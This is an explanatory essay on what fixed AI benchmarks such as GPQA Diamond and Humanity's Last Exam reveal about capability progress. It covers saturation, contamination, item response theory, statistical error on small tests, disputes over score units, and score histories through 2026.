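# What fixed benchmarks reveal about AI capability progress

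## What a fixed benchmark is and why its value is disputed

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A developer runs a new model on the set and publishes the score, which others compare with the scores of earlier and rival models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on why benchmarking has worked, dates the practice to the late 1950s. Technology executives now tell shareholders how their companies' models score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

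A benchmark is fixed if its questions and scoring rule stay the same as new models are tested. People who work on AI evaluation disagree about how useful fixed benchmarks are. Models keep improving and the questions never get harder, so the next score will nearly always be higher, and sceptics can fairly ask what anyone learns from it. Defenders can respond by asking what else could be used to compare models.

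### The parts of a benchmark

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide the content of a benchmark into four parts: the questions, the answer key, a rule for deciding whether a model's output matches the key, and a method for combining the marks into one number. Evaluators call each question or task an item. They run a model on the items using a harness, which consists of software, prompts, tools and settings. The harness usually isn't part of the benchmark, and it varies between evaluators.

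Keeping a benchmark fixed requires keeping track of changes, because its makers find errors and want to correct them. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes one scheme for doing this, for tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer. A "patch" has no real effect on scores, so old results still count. A minor change alters only the checking program, so the maintainers can re-grade saved output without rerunning the models. A major change alters the agent's environment, so the old and new scores no longer belong to one series.

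### An example: GPQA Diamond

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote in late 2023. Several experts reviewed each question, and they also tried one another's questions to check whether the chemistry ones were too hard for the physicists. This account comes from *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast conversation among staff of Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs benchmarks.

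The makers tested whether the questions were "Google-proof" by giving them to highly skilled people from outside the field. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that these people got only 34% right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes on average. Looking up facts wasn't enough; a solver also has to know which facts matter and reason from them.

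In one sample item, the test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. The shorter a state's lifetime, the more uncertain its energy, and for the shorter-lived state this uncertainty is somewhat under a millionth of an electronvolt. Only one option, a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt, is larger than that. A test-taker can easily find the uncertainty principle with a search engine, but has to recognize without its help that the principle applies here.

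Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, has 198 questions and is the part that developers usually report. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, a question qualified if the expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did.

With four options per item, blind guessing gets 25%, or about 50 items out of 198, so low scores overstate how many items a model can solve. A model that can solve a share k of the items and guesses at the rest will score about k + (1 − k)/4. GPT-4 scored 39% around the time GPQA came out. By this formula, it could solve fewer than one item in five, and fewer still if it could rule out some of the wrong options.

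People mix up the different human baselines for GPQA. On the wider GPQA collection, experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they spotted in retrospect, and non-experts scored 34%. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the 65% and 34% as scores on the 198 Diamond questions, which can't be right. Diamond's makers kept only questions that the experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, which raises the experts' score and limits the non-experts' score to a third at most.

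A fair expert baseline for Diamond therefore needs new experts. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model. A press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe* puts their score at just under 70%. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation of an open-source harness, gives an expert baseline of 65% in one place and 69.7% in another, and credits the second figure to the original paper. That figure seems more likely to be OpenAI's, since 138 correct answers on Diamond's 198 questions would be 69.7%.

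The harness can change a model's score substantially. Inspect Evals lists GPT-5.1 at 65.2% on the 198 items, while Vals AI lists the same model at 86.6% on the same items. The gap is most likely due to a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, since the whole Inspect Evals run took about two minutes. Formatting can also lower scores. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer that isn't in the prescribed form, and some models have scored below what random guessing would get for that reason alone.

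### How a fixed test wears out

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score anyone can reach in practice. Suppose the answer key for a hundred-item test has four wrong answers. A flawless solver then gets 96%, and a model that gets 99% has probably seen the key. GPQA Diamond may also have a few wrong answers in its key, so its ceiling could be below 100%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. On the Vals AI leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, the top two models score 95.45% and 95.20%, a difference of half a question. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

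Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models score close together but well below the ceiling. A set of hard proofs would be stagnant if the five best models all scored about 30%, within the margin of error of one another. The models might share a weakness, or the test might be too noisy to detect real differences between them. Scores on a stagnant test can rise again when somebody invents a better kind of model, whereas a saturated test leaves little room for improvement.

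Contamination means that a model had access to the questions or answers during training or testing. Truong and colleagues cite an example from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none out of ten recent ones. The older problems had been available on the web for the model to train on. Even with only twenty problems, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the newer problems may have been harder.

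### The two positions

Part of the case against fixed benchmarks is that they don't stay useful for long. The host of Epoch AI's podcast estimated that most last a matter of months, and the really good ones a year or two. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) calls the approach behind GPQA obsolete, meaning text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that an expert can finish in several hours. Akhtar and colleagues compared the spread among the top five models on each of 60 language benchmarks with the error expected by chance, and found 29 of the benchmarks highly saturated. However, their index treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it also counts benchmarks on which scores have merely stagnated.

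Another objection is that a predictable score provides little new information. If a developer's last model scored 91% and everyone expects the next to score between 92% and 95%, an announcement of 93% changes nobody's mind.

Developers can also prepare for a fixed public test, because it doesn't change and they know which tests journalists and customers will look at. Evaluators use the term "benchmaxxing" for building a model to score well on tests while it lags at the underlying skill. Reiter (2025) respects a few benchmarks, including the coding test SWE-bench, but concludes that large developers adjust even these tests and their leaderboard rules to raise their own scores.

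Defenders of fixed benchmarks argue that if the questions change along with the models, a higher score could mean a better model or an easier test, and only a fixed set of questions can separate the two. The set doesn't have to be especially good, either. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, which grants nearly every complaint about benchmarks ("All of this is true"), cites evidence from ImageNet, the image-recognition test that dominated the 2010s. Researchers built a deliberately different dataset called ImageNot out of noisy web data and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The models' accuracy differed between the two datasets, but their ranking stayed the same.

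Defenders also value fixed benchmarks because anyone can run a public test, so outsiders don't have to take a company's word for its score. Because GPQA Diamond is a shared set of questions, Epoch AI could compare developers' own figures with its own runs. It found gaps of 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Qwen 3 and 2.7 for Mistral Large, none bigger than chance would readily produce. The comparison covered one model per developer, so it can't rule out selective reporting elsewhere.

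The defenders' best reply to the objection that progress is foreseeable is that people foresee its direction but get its pace wrong. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, designed a programming benchmark called MirrorCode to be very hard for AI, but models had saturated many of its early tasks before its release. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, counts even that result as useful because it replaces a vague feeling that models have improved with a number. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can also be good news, since many models scoring near the maximum on a test that measures a skill may mean that they have mastered it.

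### Three questions behind one number

The two sides are often arguing about different things. People use benchmark scores to judge whether today's most capable models are better than last year's, which of two models is better, and what a model can do in practice. A fixed benchmark is better for some of these purposes than for others.

A fixed benchmark is most useful for showing whether the frontier has moved. GPT-4 got 39% on GPQA Diamond and the best models now get about 95% on the same questions, so unless there was massive leakage, something has improved. It is harder to say how much. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* accepts that scores can track milestones and loosely rank models, but objects to treating points as equal units of measurement. The units are "squishy", so a ten-point gain near the bottom may not be worth the same as one near the top. The main evidence is the record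 of scores over time and studies of how well forecasters predicted them. Contamination experiments also help by showing how much of a rise leaked questions could explain, and audits of the answer key show the highest score a model could get by answering correctly.

Choosing between two models requires more of the test. Epoch AI explains that a test separates models only in its middle range, because a bad model and a terrible one both score zero, while a very good model and a superb one both score 100%. The evaluator also has to use the same harness for both models, or the comparison can be off by as much as the 21 points between the two GPT-5.1 results. Even then, one model may have trained more on material relevant to the test. To correct for this, the Max Planck essay proposes training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test.

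A model's lead on a benchmark may not extend to similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the particular items in a benchmark from accuracy on the larger universe of similar questions. The second kind has a wider margin of error, because the benchmark's makers could have picked other items. NIST found that two models may differ significantly on the 198 GPQA Diamond items without differing significantly on questions of that sort in general. A buyer presumably cares about the second kind of accuracy. Measurement theory and linked scales therefore help most in judging which model is better. Linked scales combine many benchmarks, so a comparison doesn't depend on a single test that is useful only within a narrow range. Contamination experiments also help, because leaked questions may benefit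 one developer more than another.

People make the most careless claims about what a model can do in practice, and developers have sometimes been more careful than their audience. When o1 beat the recruited PhDs on GPQA Diamond, OpenAI wrote that this did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Burnham similarly takes a high GPQA score to mean that a model will do well on self-contained, graduate-level science questions, and leaves listeners to work out what that is worth in a laboratory. Adamczewski is less comfortable with the gap between scores and practical effects, and would have predicted in 2020 that AI able to answer such questions would affect the economy much more than it had by the time models reached 50%. Adamczewski suspects that this kind of disappointment is systematic, because real work is long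 and messy in ways that are hard to capture in a test.

Settling that disagreement takes evidence from outside the question set, not more GPQA scores. This evidence could include surveys of how people use AI at work, productivity statistics, and trials in which human judges compare a model's output on real freelance projects with work the customer accepted. According to polling in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

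## Measurement theory: how much a score can say about ability

A score of 95% on GPQA Diamond means the model answered 188 of the 198 questions correctly. The score is less reliable as a measure of something else, such as how good the model is at graduate-level science. If the evaluator ran the same model again, the number of correct answers would probably change by a few, and it would change again with a different set of 198 questions of the same kind.

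The same percentage can also come from different patterns of right and wrong answers. In NIST's tests on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, and the questions varied more in difficulty. More of the failures on the logic problems were due to chance on a particular attempt.

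### The logistic curve

People who design exams for humans have worked on this problem for decades. Their main tool is item response theory, a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In its most common form, the chance that a test-taker gets an item right is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the test-taker has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. With a = 1, a model one unit above an item's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two units and 95% at three. With a = 2, a model only one unit above gets it right 88% of the time.

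Statisticians call these units logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so a score of 50% is 0 logits and a score of 95% is about 2.9.

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) traces the simplest version, in which all items have the same discrimination, to Rasch in 1960, and the version with a separate discrimination for each item to Lord in 1980. For AI benchmarks, the models are the test-takers. An evaluator starts with a table of which models got which items right, and a computer finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the table. Nobody has to decide beforehand which questions are hard. This is an advantage, because when NIST estimated the difficulty of the GPQA Diamond items from the answers of 22 models, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

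The curve is a simplification. On a four-option item it should level off at 25% for weak models, not at zero, and evaluators can add a term for that. It also assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every item, which isn't true of a model strong in physics and weak in chemistry. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so a few answers are a poor guide to how hard an item is. Wang cites two earlier studies that found item response theory didn't work well on AI benchmarks. The estimates for individual items should therefore be treated with some caution, but the general shape of the curve is enough for what follows.

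### How much one item contributes

A single item, like a whole test, distinguishes between models only when it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. Its usefulness depends on how much the chance of success changes when ability changes a little, and on how noisy a single right-or-wrong answer is. The first is the slope of the logistic curve, a·p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. The second is the variance of a single answer, p(1 − p). Statisticians define the item's information as the slope squared divided by the variance, which is a²·p(1 − p). This formula shows how quickly an item becomes less useful as p approaches 0 or 1.

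The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an item that a model gets right half the time, 0.0475 for one it gets right 95% of the time, and 0.0099 for one it gets right 99% of the time. An evaluator would therefore need about five of the 95% items, or twenty-five of the 99% items, to learn as much about the model's ability as from one item it gets right half the time. Doubling an item's discrimination, *a*, quadruples its information if p stays the same, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains.

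Many items in real benchmarks contribute almost nothing to measuring ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the curve to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total and found that many carried little information because nearly every model passed them or nearly every model failed them. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found the same problem, which was worst at the two ends of the ability range. This makes progress harder to measure because the newest models are at the top end.

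An item's usefulness also depends on who takes the test. The GPQA Diamond questions haven't changed since 2023, but a question that separated the models of 2023 well may barely separate today's models. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, described in the first section, shows the effect of this on the scores, and the information formula explains why it happens.

### The error on 198 questions

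A test's total information about ability is the sum of the information from its separate items. The standard error of the ability estimate, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is one divided by the square root of that total. The estimate will be within about two standard errors (1.96) of the true ability 95% of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of the score itself, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The formula assumes that the questions are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The table applies both formulas to a test of 198 questions, assuming for simplicity that the questions are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1. The last column gives the smallest gap between two models' scores, one on either side of the figure in the first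 column, that chance would produce less than one time in twenty if the models were equally good.

| Score | Information per item, compared with 50% | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.55 | 0.14 | 9.8 points |
| 80% | 0.64 | 2.84 | 0.18 | 7.9 points |
| 90% | 0.36 | 2.13 | 0.24 | 5.9 points |
| 95% | 0.19 | 1.55 | 0.33 | 4.3 points |

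As a score rises from 50% to 95%, its standard error in points shrinks by a factor of 2.3, but the standard error in ability grows by the same factor. This is because the curve is much flatter near the top, so each point of score covers more ability. One point is worth about 0.04 logits around 50% and about 0.21 logits around 95%, roughly five times as much. A score reported as "95%, plus or minus 1.5" therefore gives a less precise estimate of ability than one reported as "50%, plus or minus 3.5".

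The real uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows, because questions aren't equally difficult. Suppose 180 of the 198 items have become trivial and the model gets the other 18 right 45% of the time. It still scores 95%, but only those 18 items now provide information about its ability, and the standard error rises from 0.33 to 0.47 logits. Errors in the answer key also raise the standard error. If six of the model's ten misses came from a wrong key, it made only four real mistakes on 192 sound items, and the standard error is about 0.5.

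The usual formula for a score's standard error is also unreliable near 100%. It would give a model that got all 198 items right a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks for which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the one Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. For 188 correct answers out of 198, Wilson's interval runs from 91.0% to 97.2%. It extends further below the score than above it, as it should, because there is more room below. For a perfect 198, it runs from 98.1% to 100%.

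The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times what the simple formula gave.

### Comparing two models

Two models that both score around 95% must differ by 4.3 points, or between eight and nine questions, before chance stops being a good explanation for the difference. Only ten questions remain above 95%, so a new model would have to get nearly all of them right to show, on this test alone, that it was better than its predecessor.

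Comparing the models question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. The 4.3-point figure treats the two scores as if they came from separate exams, one of which might have had easier questions. When both models answer the same questions, the effect of question difficulty mostly cancels out. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it's practical and describes the gain in precision as free.

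Suppose an older model gets 188 of 198 items right and a newer one gets 194, a gap of three points. By the separate-exams method, this gap isn't significant. But if the newer model's four misses are all among the ten items the older model missed, the models differ on only six items, and the newer model wins all six. If they were equally good, one of them would win all six about 3% of the time, the same as the chance of six coin tosses all landing the same way. So the gap probably isn't luck. If the newer model instead missed four items that the older one got right, they differ on fourteen items, split ten to four. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason for developers to publish their results item by item.

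With one run per model, six questions is also the smallest lead that could pass this test, since five wins out of five would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The lead at the top of the Vals AI leaderboard is much smaller, at half a question.

Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models in this way and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For a model scoring 95% on 198 questions, the required gap is therefore about three points, which agrees with the six questions above.

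Averaging several runs of each model helps even more. Wang separates two sources of noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question and the choice of questions, and finds that the first is usually larger when two models are compared on the same items. Averaging repeated runs can remove this variation. In Wang's example, two models score around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With single runs, an evaluator who treats their scores as separate needs a gap of 11 points to tell them apart, and one who pairs the comparison needs 8. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points is enough.

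Averaging repeated runs can establish only one of the two kinds of accuracy that NIST distinguishes, accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Even a thousand runs of two models on GPQA Diamond wouldn't show whether the lower-scoring model would have done better than the other on a different set of 198 questions.

Each of these gaps is the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant. A true difference has to be larger to be detected reliably. Miller gives an example with 198 questions whose difficulty is spread evenly, which puts the average score around 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better, the true gap has to be 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Detecting a three-point gap with the same reliability would take nearly a thousand questions, even with no noise in the answers.

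Errors of this size make it hard to rank competing models, but they are small compared with the rise from 39% to 95% on GPQA Diamond, which is about fifteen standard errors.

### The missing unit

Adding more questions would solve most of the problems described so far, but we still wouldn't know how much of a difference in ability one point represents.

Measurement theorists distinguish several kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length does, so "twice as much" makes sense. A benchmark score is a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, since 60 is twice as many as 30. But people who plot scores over time are usually interested in ability, for which the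 score may be only ordinal.

Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* traces the distortion to the choice of tasks. If a benchmark's makers happen to choose many tasks of similar difficulty, scores will rise sharply when models reach that level. Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, where a 20-point gain means 60 more problems solved. That gain could come from a model that is much better at mathematics, or from one that has picked up a single skill that solves 60 rather similar problems.

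Even when the choice of tasks doesn't distort the scores, steady improvement in ability doesn't plot as a straight line. Suppose a series of models gains one logit a year on a test with equally difficult items, starting two logits below their difficulty. The yearly scores would be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. On a chart, progress would seem to speed up, hold steady and then slow down, though the models improved by the same amount every year.

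One possible fix is to convert every score to logits. A move from 40% to 60% is then 0.81 units, one from 60% to 80% is 0.98, and one from 95% to 99% is 1.65. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) says that its method for combining benchmarks would amount to this conversion if there were only one benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the same curve.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that converting benchmark scores to ability assumes a unit rather than discovering one. The logistic curve is a convention, and other curves fit benchmark scores about as well but give different distances in ability. Lewis points to a test by Ho and colleagues in which a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, fitted their data as well as the logistic curve did. On the straight line, the moves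 from 50% to 65% and from 80% to 95% are equal steps in ability. On the logistic curve, the second step is two and a half times as large as the first. Because both curves fit equally well, we can't tell from the data whether the second step was larger.

Lewis then considers a better test, in which every item has the same discrimination, as in Rasch's version. The logit would then be a real unit, because each extra unit of ability would multiply the odds of success by about 2.7 on every item, easy or hard. But it would measure ability to answer the test's questions, and converting that to ability at mathematics or science is a separate step that is not guaranteed to preserve distances. Alternatively, the evaluator could drop the assumption about the curve's shape and require only that more able models do better on every item, an approach called Mokken scaling. This fits far more kinds of data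 but only ranks the models.

The argument affects claims that AI progress has sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Both this measure and Epoch's index appear to accelerate in 2024, and people have taken their agreement as confirmation that progress sped up. Lewis suspects that the same artefact affects both. METR's tasks come mainly from two sets, one of very short software actions, which makes up roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks, and one of longer tasks. The trend steepens at about the point when models finish the first set and start on the second. The slope of the logistic curve is proportional to the discrimination, a, so if the longer tasks have higher discrimination, steady progress will look faster when models reach them.

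Lewis gives evidence that the two sets don't belong on one curve. Changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it had failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%, even though a model shouldn't look less capable for failing less often. This happens because a single curve is a compromise between the two sets. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

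A real acceleration is still entirely plausible, because models that reason at length before answering arrived at about the same time. Lewis doesn't claim to have ruled it out. The kink in the chart is poor evidence either way, because both explanations predict it.

### Replies to the argument

Some forum replies to the two posts propose a better unit. One, on Vaintrob's post, suggests Elo ratings, which are used in chess. Each benchmark becomes a set of contests between models, and a model's rating depends on how often it wins. Lewis accepts that this gives a real unit, the odds of winning, but objects that it doesn't carry over to anything else. Beating another model in 999 out of 1,000 programming contests doesn't make a model a thousand times better at programming, because it might be only slightly better but very consistent.

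Another commenter proposed measuring the percentage of humans that a model outperforms at a task people care about. Ordinary readers can understand this measure, and employers already use tests to sort people into jobs. But a percentile is only a rank, so passing the median person and passing the best expert might take very different amounts of improvement. The measure also can't show further improvement once a model outperforms everyone.

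If scores have followed a straight line for years, extending the line may still predict future scores well, even if equal score gains don't represent equal gains in ability. A forecaster can check that prediction against later scores without knowing how much ability a point represents. The problem comes when someone takes the forecast to mean that models' ability will improve as much next year as it did last year.

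Vaintrob is less worried about measures with natural units, including METR's time horizons, since a minute is the same length anywhere on the scale. Lewis isn't convinced that this helps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Few people believe that, so even here capability must be some other, unknown function of the minutes.

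A commenter on Lewis's post compared benchmarking to engineering, where people also lack perfect scales. Engineers list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep checking it. Researchers could do the same with benchmarks. If models scoring above 80% on some test are useful to chemists and models scoring below 60% aren't, a chemist can use that fact without a theory of intelligence. This approach requires data on outcomes, which a benchmark alone can't provide.

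Lewis's argument is strongest against fine comparisons, and Lewis accepts some coarse ones. Changing the shape of the curve moves individual models but leaves the overall upward trend much the same. People can also rank some differences by size without a unit of measurement. In Lewis's example, most people would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Similarly, the gap between GPT-4 and today's best models is surely bigger than the gap between two models released last month.

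### What doesn't depend on the unit

A claim about scores needs equal units if stretching or squeezing parts of the scale, without changing the order of the scores, could make the claim false.

The order of models is the same on any version of the scale, since the model with the higher score still has the higher score. That model may not be better at everything, though. Vaintrob noted that one Gemini 3 model seemed to be ahead on FrontierMath's ordinary problems while another was ahead on the hardest tier, so their order depended on the mix of problems. Dates also stay the same. If a developer's models first reached 70% in March, they reached that mark in March on any version of the scale. But an error in the score can make the date wrong. Around 70% on 198 questions, the standard error is over three points, so chance can easily make one release look like the first to cross the line when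 the next release was really the first.

Because the dates on which systems reach a given score are safe to compare, the lags between those dates are too. An analyst can say that one company matched another's score eight months later, and months are a real unit. The lag may differ at another score, so it's better to report lags at several scores. The cost of reaching a given score can be compared in the same way, so a fixed benchmark is a good tool for tracking how fast a given level of performance gets cheaper.

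Scores also support some comparisons of the size of gains. If two models both score 40%, and one's successor scores 60% while the other's scores 80%, the second successor improved more, because its gain includes all of the first one's. This reasoning doesn't apply when the gains cover different parts of the scale. The scores alone can't establish whether going from 40% to 60% was a bigger improvement than going from 60% to 80%.

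Claims about pace fail the test. "Progress has slowed from 20 points a year to five" is true of the scores, but stretching parts of the scale can turn the same history into a steady rise or an acceleration. Claims such as "halfway to expert level" and "twice as capable" fail for the same reason.

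## Score histories: how expert-question tests rise and fill up

Scores on the best-known expert-question tests have followed much the same course. The best models' scores start low, rise most of the way within two or three years, and then cluster near the top.

MMLU was the first of these tests to fill up. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2021, and by late 2024 the leading models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had mostly solved it, according to Fortune (2025). Elon Musk complained to Hendrycks that the questions were only at undergraduate level and asked for some suited to a world-class expert. That conversation inspired Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much harder set of 2,500 questions made by the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and a consortium of contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper describing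 HLE, reports that the best MMLU scores are above 90%.

### GPQA Diamond from 39% to 96%

GPQA Diamond has a better record than most tests because Vals AI ran 138 models on the same 198 questions before it stopped running the test. Using one evaluator removes many of the harness differences that make scores hard to compare. The table lists some of the strongest models of their time. All the scores are from Vals AI except GPT-4's, which dates from around the test's launch, and none of the runs used tools. The last column gives each score in logits, the log-odds unit from the previous section.

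| Model | Date | Score | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Late 2023 | 39% | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.25% | 0.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.23% | 1.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.09% | 1.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 88.13% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.67% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.45% | 3.0 |

Measured in points, progress seems to slow a lot, from over three points a month in 2024 to about one a month by late 2025. The gain in logits stays between 0.1 and 0.2 a month, with no clear trend. For the reasons Gregory Lewis gives, neither measure shows whether the models' ability improved at a steady pace, but the fall in points per month is clearly poor evidence of a slowdown.

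After February 2026 the scores stop rising on either scale. Vals AI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and several newer Gemini models, and none beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's 189 correct answers. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest scores since then. OpenAI reports 96.0%, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 96.3% at one reasoning setting and 96.1% at a setting that allows more reasoning, a difference of less than half a question.

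The models kept improving during this time, but their GPQA Diamond scores barely rose. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA Diamond and on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 research tasks that an agent carries out on a computer. The GPQA Diamond score rose from 94.6% to 96.0%, a gain of under three questions, while the score on the research tasks rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 likewise gained about two questions over Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, and its score on the research tasks rose from 21.4% to 52.6%.

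The ranking of the top models isn't much use either. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap and fast model, scores 95.3% on GPQA Diamond, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests complex work on a computer, Gemini scores 19.1% and Claude scores 55.8%. Gemini might be a little better at science questions, but its lead is about three questions, and a lead of fewer than six could easily be luck, as shown in the previous section.

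Some recent scores also combine the work of two models. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering certain biology and chemistry questions, and evaluators can choose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them instead. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with this fallback in Vals AI's evaluation. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score would fall to 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 75 of the roughly 184 correct answers, so the higher score isn't purely a measure of Fable 5. The lower score isn't a fair measure of Fable 5's knowledge of science either, since the model may well have been able to answer the questions it refused.

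### Retiring GPQA Diamond

Vals AI archived GPQA Diamond because of saturation. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the Intelligence Index, its combined score for ranking models, calling it an exceptional test that models had saturated. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic already considered the test saturated by June, when the company's own result was 94%.

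Artificial Analysis added two tests in the same update. AA-Briefcase gives agents office projects that would take people weeks, and GDP.pdf contains questions about long professional documents. Artificial Analysis also doubled the weight of private test material in the index to 40%, to make the index harder for developers to game.

These decisions make sense for ranking the best models, but GPQA Diamond is still useful for comparing weaker ones. Vals AI's list includes recent small models that score from 35% to 85%, a range where the test separates models well. The test can also show how fast a given level of performance gets cheaper. Going by the prices and token counts on the list, o1 scored 73.23% at about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model from 2026, scored 77.53% at about 0.6 cents a question, a fiftieth of the price. Extending that comparison to future models requires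 an evaluator to keep running the test on them. Artificial Analysis still publishes GPQA Diamond scores separately from its index, so the series continues for now.

### How HLE began with such low scores

HLE's questions came from an open competition with $500,000 in prizes. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each question needed a short, definite answer that a web search wouldn't quickly turn up. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Mathematics questions make up 41% of the set. About a quarter of all the questions are multiple-choice, and 14% include an image.

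Before a human reviewer saw a question, several leading models tried to answer it. Questions with written answers went forward only if the models got them wrong, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went forward. Because contributors could alter a question and try again, these figures don't show what share of the experts' questions the models could answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions, and the organisers picked a public set and a private set. They hold back the private set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public questions.

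Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test's official results page, describes further changes to the test after its January 2025 launch. Until March, the makers paid people to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, checked these by hand, and removed the ones that were easy to look up. They finalized the public set of 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025.

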